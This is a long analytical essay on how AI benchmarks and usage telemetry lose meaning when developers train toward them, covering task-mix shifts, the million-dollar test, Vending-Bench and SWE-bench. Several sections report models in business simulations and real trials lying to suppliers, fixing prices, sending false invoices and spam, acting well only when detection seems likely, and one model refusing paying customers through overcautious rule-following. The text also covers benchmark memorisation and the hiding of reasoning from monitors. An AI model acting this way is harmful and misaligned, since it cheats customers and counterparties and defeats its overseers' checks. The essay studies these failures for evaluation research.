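Claude estimated both the human time and the success rate, so errors in its judgement could affect every figure. Somewhat reassuringly, its success rate fell as the human time for a task rose, which Anthropic compares to the pattern in benchmarks of long tasks. But the decline may be less steep than it would be for whole jobs, because users can split a job into smaller tasks. A freelancer who knows that Claude cannot replace the clinic's system in one go will ask for it in forty pieces. The log will then contain forty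 short tasks, most of them successful, even if the system never works.

### When the mix of tasks changes

A success rate from telemetry depends on what people choose to delegate as well as on what the system can do. Take an agent that succeeds at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If users give it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

If they learn from experience and give it four easy tasks for every hard one, the rate becomes

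0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

The agent has not changed at all, yet its measured success rate has risen by 18 points.

Changes in how people use AI can also hide progress. Suppose a new version succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and because it is better, users now give it four hard tasks for every easy one. Its overall success rate will be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, the same as the old version achieved with an even mix.

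OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks of similar length, but the mix of tasks can still change within a group. Suppose a group contained only the two kinds of work that Udinmwen describes, training-run checks with a 79% success rate and other work with a 25% rate. Raising the share of checks from 10% to 40% would then lift the overall rate from about 30% to 47%. A similar shift may have happened, since OpenAI reported in September that the use of agents for technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably since January. A change in mix is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because success rates also more than doubled in the group of longer tasks, but it could plausibly explain a good part of it.

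Other records also show that people's habits change quickly. According to NeuronFeed's summary of Anthropic's March report, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November 2025 to 19% in February. OpenAI found that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of its business staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, so some of them were doing work that used to need a specialist.

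The mix of tasks people delegate to AI also differs from the mix in their work as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a study of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, but only an estimated 27.6% of their working time. An agent that did well on a typical Claude Code session might do much worse on a typical hour of research.

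In METR's second trial, programmers held back the tasks on which AI would help them most, so the trial probably understated the benefits of AI. A success rate from telemetry probably overstates what AI can do across a whole job, because people don't give AI the tasks they expect it to fail. More data would not correct this, because even a million conversations, which would bring the chance error in the rate below a tenth of a percentage point, would still omit the tasks that nobody delegated.

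### Correcting for what people delegate

Analysts can remove changes in the mix by keeping the weights fixed. If *s*ₖ is the success rate on tasks of type *k*, and *w*ₖ is that type's share of some standard workload, the adjusted rate is

*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

and the same weights apply every month. In the example with the unchanged agent, fixed weights of one half give 50% before and after users change their habits. For the improved version they give 65%, so the progress becomes visible.

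Anthropic did something similar in the June edition of its index, using a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how much Claude decides for itself. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks, and the rest because they used it for different tasks.

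The weights should ideally come from records of all work, including work that nobody gave to an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed an index of how much AI research and development AI does itself. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how the company built it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents from July and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how far AI had taken it over.

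Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the work fully autonomously. Changes in what people delegate affect this index much less than they affect a success rate, because tasks that nobody delegates still count in the total. But the index measures how much of the work Claude does, and staff could hand over more work without getting better results. A fixed task list also goes out of date as researchers start doing things that nobody did in July.

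Weights cannot help with tasks that people never delegate, because those tasks have no measured success rate. A company could measure it by delegating tasks at random. Staff would write down each task before starting it, and one in twenty, chosen at random, would go to an agent whether or not anyone expected the agent to succeed. The success rate on those tasks would be an unbiased estimate for the whole workload, and 400 of them would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Staff would probably mind this less than METR's programmers minded working without AI, since they would only have to wait while the agent tries. They could still leave a task off the list if they thought an agent might do it badly, so someone would have to compare the list with the work that people actually did.

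Following the same people over time is an easier way to deal with part of the selection problem. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Because the study compares each person with their earlier self, the increase cannot simply reflect more productive people being keener on AI. But people may adopt a tool just when they have work that suits it, so the comparison does less to rule out selection of tasks.

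Even with a perfectly representative set of tasks, the model that judges success makes mistakes, and people need to audit it. Experts could examine a random sample of sessions and work out two rates: the share *a* of real successes that the model counts as successes, and the share *b* of real failures that it also counts as successes. If the model reports a success rate *r*, the true rate is

*p* = (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

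With *a* = 90% and *b* = 20%, a reported rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of about 37%. If *b* had been 10% a few months earlier, the same true rate would have produced a reported rate of about 40%, and the six-point rise since then would be entirely due to the change in the judge's *b*. Experts therefore have to repeat the audit for newer agents, as with the model judge for the Remote Labor Index.

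### How telemetry can become a target

A developer can train on users' conversations if its terms allow it. Next month's requests will resemble last month's, so the success rate should rise. Most of this gain is real, since users get better help with their work. But the model may have improved much less on work that nobody brings to it yet, such as the jobs of people who don't use AI. That gap would not show up in telemetry, which covers only what current users ask for.

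Tuning a product to raise its acceptance rate can do more harm. A coding assistant might make 1,000 suggestions a day, of which programmers accept 300. If its developer changes it to make only the 400 suggestions that programmers are most likely to accept, they might accept 240. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 60%, but programmers get 60 fewer suggestions they can use. They may still prefer this version because they have fewer bad suggestions to read, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they do.

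Acceptance is also weaker evidence when people have no time to check the work. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. People this short of time may accept mediocre work if the agent summarizes it confidently, and a developer that trains on acceptance would reinforce the confident summaries along with the good work.

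A count of tasks completed without human help has a similar weakness. If agents could finish 46 of every 100 tasks alone, but researchers stepped in on a random half of all runs, the log would contain only 23 unaided successes. If the researchers stopped interrupting, it would contain 46, with no change in the agents. These are OpenAI's figures for two-to-four-hour tasks, used here only to show how large the effect could be. Still, in October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, and someone watching four agents has less time to interrupt any of them.

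The company also decides which figures to publish. With dozens of measures to choose from, it can report those that moved in the direction it likes. That direction can vary with the audience, since investors may welcome evidence that AI is speeding up research while regulators may find it alarming. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data. Even outsiders with much closer access may be unable to share what they learn. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative.

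A company can limit its own freedom to choose what it reports by announcing its measures in advance and publishing them on fixed dates, whatever the results. When the records are public, outsiders can also choose their own measures. Epoch AI studied code changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository and had three leading models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that the models estimated would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. OpenAI did not choose this measure, but its employees may write and approve many of the changes. The human times are also, again, estimates by models.

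### Asking the users

Logs contain little about what the work was worth or what people would have done without AI, so researchers also ask users. In a May 2026 survey of technical workers, METR asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast, while the reported gains in value were smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected such a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand, like the text-message reminders for the clinic. Telemetry would record the reminders as a success that saved a lot of time.

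The survey also has a selection problem. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. METR's first trial showed that developers tend to misjudge their own speed, and METR's own employees, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

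Combining surveys with logs can expose some of these errors. For the June edition of its index, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. People who handed over whole tasks more often also thought AI could do a larger share of their work. They may have learned this from experience or delegated more because they already believed it. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, so their answers don't represent the workforce.

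People may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up for AI. In OpenAI's November survey of 101 people, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. In METR's survey, the median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. But these trades were hypothetical, and METR considers the answers it collected weak evidence, partly because most of the tools' benefit goes to employers. It suggests also asking employers, and making the trade real for some respondents by taking away their AI tools for a month.

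## The case for letting developers train on consequential tasks

All four designs try to make it difficult or pointless to train towards a test. Some people think this is necessary only because most tests are poor substitutes for work. A developer that trains a model on puzzles may end up with a model that is good at puzzles and little else. But a developer that trains a model until it can replace a clinic's appointment system has a model that can do useful work. In the terms of Goodhart's law, the measure and the goal are the same, so training that improves one also improves the other.

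Companies that sell training environments come closest to making this case openly. An environment is a simulated workplace with tasks and a scorer, where a model can practise by reinforcement learning. Mechanize, which sells environments to leading AI developers, describes its grades as rewards "teaching models how to complete real-world tasks effectively". Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, promised in *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) to build environments and evaluations that "capture the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including long tasks with no clear criteria for success. They have a financial interest in the argument, since they estimate the potential market in the United States alone at $18 trillion a year, the total its workers earn.

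Scale AI helped create a test, the Remote Labor Index, and also sells training environments. According to Scale AI, its scorers check for measurable changes in a system, not just plausible text, which should stop a model from earning rewards with a convincing report about work it never did. Scale AI's *RL Environments* advertises an environment based on the anonymised records of a mobile game studio with 51 employees. In *Expert-built RL environments*, another vendor, Invisible, offers training for agents that "need to do more than pass a test".

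An argument can be sound even if the people making it profit from it. But calling this kind of training benign can mean that the score stays accurate, so a model with a high score can do the job. It can also mean that the result is useful to whoever wanted the job done, or that it is safe for everyone else. The argument about the clinic supports only the first claim, which could be true of a model even if the other two are false.

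### The million-dollar test

The million-dollar test, the extreme example in the 2023 call for benchmarks, seems ideal for this view. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed it to find out whether a machine was "capable of making a meaningful impact in the world", according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. The AI would get $100,000 and a few months to follow an instruction that Analytics India Magazine quotes as "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform". It would have to think of a product, write a business plan, find a manufacturer and list the item for sale (Fortune, 2023). No answer key can leak, and a developer that trains for the test would seem to need a model that is good at business.

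Even here, a pass can be misleading. Suppose a model with no business skill stakes the whole $100,000 on a fair bet that pays out ten times the stake. It reaches a million dollars 10% of the time. No other series of fair bets can do better, because the expected balance stays at $100,000 and a chance *p* of ending with a million therefore has to satisfy

*p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000

If each run has a 10% chance of success and the developer runs the test 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Suleyman's condition that the money must come from retail rules out casinos, but a model can still spend everything on one shipment of a toy that may not sell at Christmas. If only the runs that reach a million earn a reward, reinforcement learning will favour large gambles over a steady business that turns $100,000 into $300,000.

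Publishing every run would expose a model that gambles, and rewarding the model in proportion to its profit would remove the incentive to prefer a gamble. The score would then be a good measure of profit in the markets where the model was tested. Whether it would also predict profit in other markets depends on how similar they are to the tested ones.

### A task set is a sample of a job

"A model trained until it can do the job can do the job" is true of the whole job, but developers train on a finite set of tasks taken from it. Suppose that replacing an appointment system varies in ten ways, such as the format of the old records, the number of doctors and the rules for cancellations, and that each has five common options. The job then has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions, and a developer with 10,000 environments would cover about 0.1% of them.

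Like a freelancer, a model doesn't need to see every combination and may learn the general skill from far fewer. But it may instead learn habits that work only in the environments it practised in, and it would score well there either way. To find out which happened, a tester needs jobs that the developer has not trained on. The argument for open training therefore still depends on held-out tasks, at least for checking the result.

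Sellers of environments can reply that theirs are becoming more realistic. The history of one benchmark suggests how this works and how much a simulation can leave out. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, which meant ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule and rarely recovered. Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, also put AI-run vending machines in real places. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), for instance, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month.

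Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added problems that its real machines had run into, including suppliers who try to cheat, late deliveries, wholesalers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Training a model to perfection on the first version might not have prepared it for dishonest suppliers, who can cost it a lot of money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

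### When the best shop sells nothing

Andon Labs has since tried something close to Suleyman's test with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a browser, email and a way to take card payments, but no human help, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit.

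All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, worth about $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. It spent heavily on advertising, lost $203 per business and came second. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business and made one sale.

The score was accurate in that Astra did lose the least money. But an investor who wanted a working business would learn more from Fable's sales, and Fable's customers got something they wanted. A program that left all the money in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. If a developer had used this score as a reward, the easiest improvement for a model to learn would have been to do no business. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, adds that Astra's preference for doing nothing was based more on pessimism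 than on data.

This problem should shrink as models get better at business, because a shop that earns a profit scores higher than one that stays shut. Fable was not hopelessly far behind, since it converted 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Three days is also a short time to recover the cost of starting a business. With a longer trial and better models, profit would be a more useful reward, though it would still leave out everyone's interests except the owner's.

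The results also give a little evidence on how well a simulation predicts real trade. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Fable 5.1 had earned $5,422, about a third of what GPT-6 Astra earned. The next version of Fable then made nearly all the real sales, which the simulation result would not have suggested. However, the model versions differed, and five businesses per model are too few for a firm conclusion.

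### What models did for profit

In the vending simulations, a model can earn a high score at other people's expense. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model is told that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored on its own balance.

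Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the conduct of recent models. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's written reasoning shows it made the number up. The balances below come from solo runs, and the examples of conduct come from both versions.

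| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
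| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

The most profitable model, Astra, was honest, so a high score doesn't require deception. But GPT-6 Sol lied and earned only 7% less, and nobody could tell from their balances which model had cheated its suppliers. A developer that trained on the balance would reinforce both models' methods.

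Some of the lies were calculated. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged those lower prices. Months earlier, Opus 4.6 had told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it also ordered from competitors. According to Claude World, an unofficial site about Anthropic's models, this won it a 40% price cut. On a drink that costs $1.50 and sells for $2.15, a cut that large would raise the profit from 65 cents to $1.25. If a lie like that works in even a fraction of practice runs, reinforcement learning will favour it.

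Collusion was common too. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 arena game in which Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. The scoring did not take into account the customers, who would have paid more under the agreement.

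Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 did so in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 5% of the time, so the difference between them is uncertain. It is much clearer that both colluded in a substantial share of runs.

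None of this shows that training on business tasks made the models behave this way, which Andon Labs did not test. The models were also acting in a simulation with no real victims, and some of them identified it as one. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The simulations may therefore exaggerate what the same models would do to real customers.

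Real victims did not always change how models behaved, however. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for work it had not done, and the seven models' false invoices totalled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. The experimenters voided the invoices at once, and none of the models earned anything. But if a few strangers had paid, a profit score would have counted the payments as a success.

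Losing money may add to the temptation. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum et al., 2026) simulated an economy of small businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt. It reports that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the tools offering a way out were often harmful, such as dealings on the dark web. The experimenters made those tools available to the agents, so the results are better evidence of what agents will do when such options are easy to find than of how often they would look for them.

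### Tasks on which success is the danger

Better scoring would not make some tasks safe to train on, because the harm comes from doing the task well. This is true even if fraud is a defect in the scoring, as a seller of environments could argue. Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks describes an agent built on GPT-4 that tried to deceive a volunteer into giving up a password. It researched the volunteer online and wrote a reasonable email, but the web page it made was unconvincing. Open Philanthropy suggested using steps like these as the easier tasks on its ladder. That is a good design for a tester who wants early warning, but a developer that trained on the same ladder would get a model that is better at stealing passwords, even with accurate scoring.

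Suleyman's million-dollar test has a milder version of this problem. A system that can earn a million dollars by itself, even honestly, can also pay for computing power and hire people. Petersson points out that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the system to acquire capital, and Open Philanthropy expected a model that passed the test to pose massive risks and to have a large effect on the economy.

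Opinions differ most about automating AI research. Barnett and colleagues want to automate the whole economy "as soon as possible" because they expect abundance and much higher living standards. Someone who thinks safety research needs more time would count faster growth in AI capability as a harm, even if every benchmark score were correct. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether anyone should train models to do this work even if they agreed completely about what the models can do.

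### Scoring conduct as well

For ordinary work, the natural reply is to score conduct as well as the outcome. Suleyman's test has moved in this direction. Agarwal reports in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026) that when Suleyman restated the test in January 2026, he asked whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for proposals covered only capability and excluded proposals to measure values or ethics.

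The law is a low standard, since a business can treat people badly without breaking it, and someone still has to notice when an agent does break it. A tester could instead write its own rules and deduct a fine for each violation. Let *g* be what a lie earns, *d* the chance that the scorer detects it and *F* the fine. On average, lying then pays whenever

*g* > *d* · *F*

If a lie saves $100, the fine is $500 and the scorer catches one lie in ten, the expected fine is only $50. Raising the fine above $1,000 makes that lie unprofitable. But training can also lower *d*, the share of lies the scorer catches. If the model finds a kind of lie that the scorer catches only one time in twenty, the fine has to exceed $2,000. The developer will not know this, because it sees only the lies its scorer catches.

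A conduct score that developers train on has the same weakness as any other training target. Suppose a model tells 20 lies in a run and the scorer catches half of them. After more training, the scorer reports four lies instead of ten. The model may now tell eight lies, with the scorer still catching half, or it may still tell 20 and hide them better.

Andon Labs saw some signs of this kind of selectivity. Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act rather than how much harm it does. Opus 4.8 declined some misconduct, apparently to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that behaves well to avoid getting caught may behave worse when detection seems unlikely.

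Results from one conduct test may also not carry over to another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that on 25 July 2026 Anthropic described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Andon Labs' finding about the cartels appeared within days. Both can be right, because Andon Labs' arena combined rivals, a profit motive and a management that never intervened. The next version, Opus 5.5, stayed out of cartels but still lied to suppliers. Anthropic may have trained against the misconduct that drew attention and left a related kind alone. Alternatively, the model may have improved generally but treat price-fixing as a crime and bluffing as normal negotiation. Andon Labs' results don't favour either explanation.

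Some conduct measures should remain more reliable than others after training. A tester can compare the price a model quoted to a supplier with the price in its order history, or check whether a promised refund left the account. A model can improve on these measures only by behaving differently, at least towards the people the checks cover. The other half of Andon Labs' definition of a lie is less reliable under training because it depends on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for admitting to a lie in its reasoning, the model may leave out the admission and still lie. Testers therefore have good reason to keep some conduct checks secret and never let developers use them as rewards, even when developers may train on the business task itself.

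Rules for conduct can also make a model useless. Make Me a Million-Bench banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. Under these rules, Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. GPT-6.2 Astra was even more cautious. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. A model can avoid cheating anyone by doing no business, so a tester who adds marks for good conduct to a profit score should also require a minimum amount of completed work.

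## What a score still tells us once developers aim at it

A high score can come from real capability, from preparation for that particular test, or from luck. People who argue about benchmarks mostly agree on this and disagree about the proportions. A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise:

*S* = *C* + *G* + *N*

Here *S* is an AI model's score and *C* is its real capability at the kind of work the test represents. The target-specific gain, *G*, is the amount that training for the test adds to the score without making the model better at the work. *N* is noise, such as a lucky choice of tasks.

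If the three parts are independent, capability explains this share of the differences between models' scores:

Var(*C*) / (Var(*C*) + Var(*G*) + Var(*N*))

Suppose capability has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.25. If no developer trains for the test, *G* is zero for every model, and capability explains 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores. If some developers train for it much harder than others, so that *G* has a variance of 1, the share falls to 1/2.25, or 44%.

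If the values are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two models is the more capable one about 85% of the time before anyone trains for the test and 73% of the time afterwards. With noise alone, as in the earlier example of Goodhart's law, a ten-point lead on the test corresponds on average to a lead of about eight points in real capability. With the target-specific gain, it corresponds to only 4.4. The score is then much less informative, but it still identifies the more capable model far more often than a coin toss would. Adding tasks to the test would not help much, because that reduces only the noise, and even with no noise a ten-point lead would correspond to only five points of real capability.

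These shares apply to comparisons between models. If every developer gained the same 20 points, *G* would have no variance and the ranking would be as accurate as before. But anyone who read the score as the chance that a model could do the clinic's job would overestimate that chance by 20 points. If the shared gain grew every year, it would also make progress look faster than it was.

The independence assumption can fail in either direction. Training for the test may also raise real capability, as sellers of training environments argue. Suppose the training adds an amount with variance 1 to the scores, and a fraction *k* of each added point is real improvement. Capability's share (the squared correlation between score and capability) is then

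(1 + *k*)² / (2.25 · (1 + *k*²))

which is 44% if none of the gain is real, 80% if half of it is and 89% if all of it is. On the other hand, developers with weaker models may train hardest for the test in order to catch up. If capability and target-specific gain have a correlation of −0.5, the share drops to 20%. The GSM1k results looked a little like this, since the leading models hardly dropped on the fresh copy while some less capable families did.

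The dispute is therefore about how large the gain is, how much it differs between developers and how much of it is real. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, training on Arena data doubled the win rate but had little benefit elsewhere, so *k* must have been small. But that experiment used short questions, and the evidence on coding is more mixed.

### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where somebody reported a fault or requested a change and a programmer later dealt with it. The model gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Automatic tests that the model doesn't see then check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

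The original SWE-bench of 2023 contained many unfair problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 programmers screened 1,699 of them. Three people looked at each problem, and a serious objection from any one excluded it. This removed 68% of the problems, and OpenAI chose 500 from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. The programmers estimated that fewer than one problem in ten would take more than an hour, so the benchmark was much closer to a test of component skills than to the clinic's job. OpenAI also warned at launch that large models had probably seen some of the material in training.

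Developers soon reported the score with almost every major release. The best result reached 74.9% by late summer 2025 and 80.9% six months later. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, scored 93.9% in April 2026. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for its successor, Mythos 5, in June.

OpenAI had stopped reporting the score by then. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) detailed the audit mentioned earlier, which covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working patch that used another name would fail.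 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features, as in one problem whose tests covered three faults when its description covered only one.

By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, or 16%. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the figure was between 5% and 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If nobody could solve the flawed problems without inside knowledge, an honest score could not exceed about 84%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have solved at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the answers or guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions. Some of the flaws may also have been less serious than OpenAI thought, since o3 may have solved those problems in some of its 64 attempts.

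OpenAI found direct evidence that other models had memorized some of the problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 rounds. Each could reproduce the original patch or exact details of the description for some problems, and in one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement at real software work.

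The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it shows that models remembered some answers but not how many points this added. Anthropic tried to estimate the effect in its April report on Mythos Preview. It had a Claude model compare every patch with the original and rate the probability that the patch was memorised. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models looked suspicious and recalculated the scores. Mythos Preview had led the older Opus 4.6 by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified. A strict filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of three related benchmarks and reduced its lead by at most 3.5 points.

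Anthropic has an interest in this result and acknowledges that its detectors are imperfect. It also found one patch that reproduced the original's helper functions exactly, and signs that Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder problems. Still, if the detectors work reasonably well, memorisation explains only a minor part of the lead. The filter cannot detect practice on thousands of similar repairs, because a model trained that way writes its own patches. Anthropic points out that Mythos Preview also improved on internal tests that were in no training data. This rules out memorisation as the explanation for those gains, but not practice on similar tasks.

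OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement, but it ran into much the same problems. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A review aided by AI agents found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers found 34.1% broken. Some of the broken tasks rejected good solutions, while others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could raise or lower a score. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026.

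The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that after the firm substituted another test, OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. The ranking would reverse like this if aiming at a particular test had raised some models' scores on it more than others', but differences in how testers run the models could also explain it. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro was 58.6%.

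### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

A score can also mislead even when the tests are fair and no model has seen the answers, because maintainers want more from a patch than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the source of the maintainers' verdicts mentioned earlier, measured how much this matters. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

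Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

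The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke something else or did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt, whereas a human programmer whose patch is rejected normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The study is therefore strong evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues, but weaker evidence about what the same models could do with feedback.

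It is harder to tell whether the gap was growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12. We would expect the gap to grow if developers were training for the tests, but these figures are too uncertain to show that it did.

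METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit on how often tests reject good patches. METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they found an acceptable patch for only one problem. OpenAI found tests that rejected correct solutions in most of the problems it audited. But OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and maintainers may reject a working patch because it is untidy. METR's sample is also so small that the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

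If review lowered every model's score equally, it would leave the ranking alone. METR found, however, that GPT-5 wrote considerably worse code than Anthropic's models by the maintainers' standards. A newer benchmark shows a larger difference of this kind. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives two scores for each model, one for solving the task and a "tasteful" one that also takes account of design and style:

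| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

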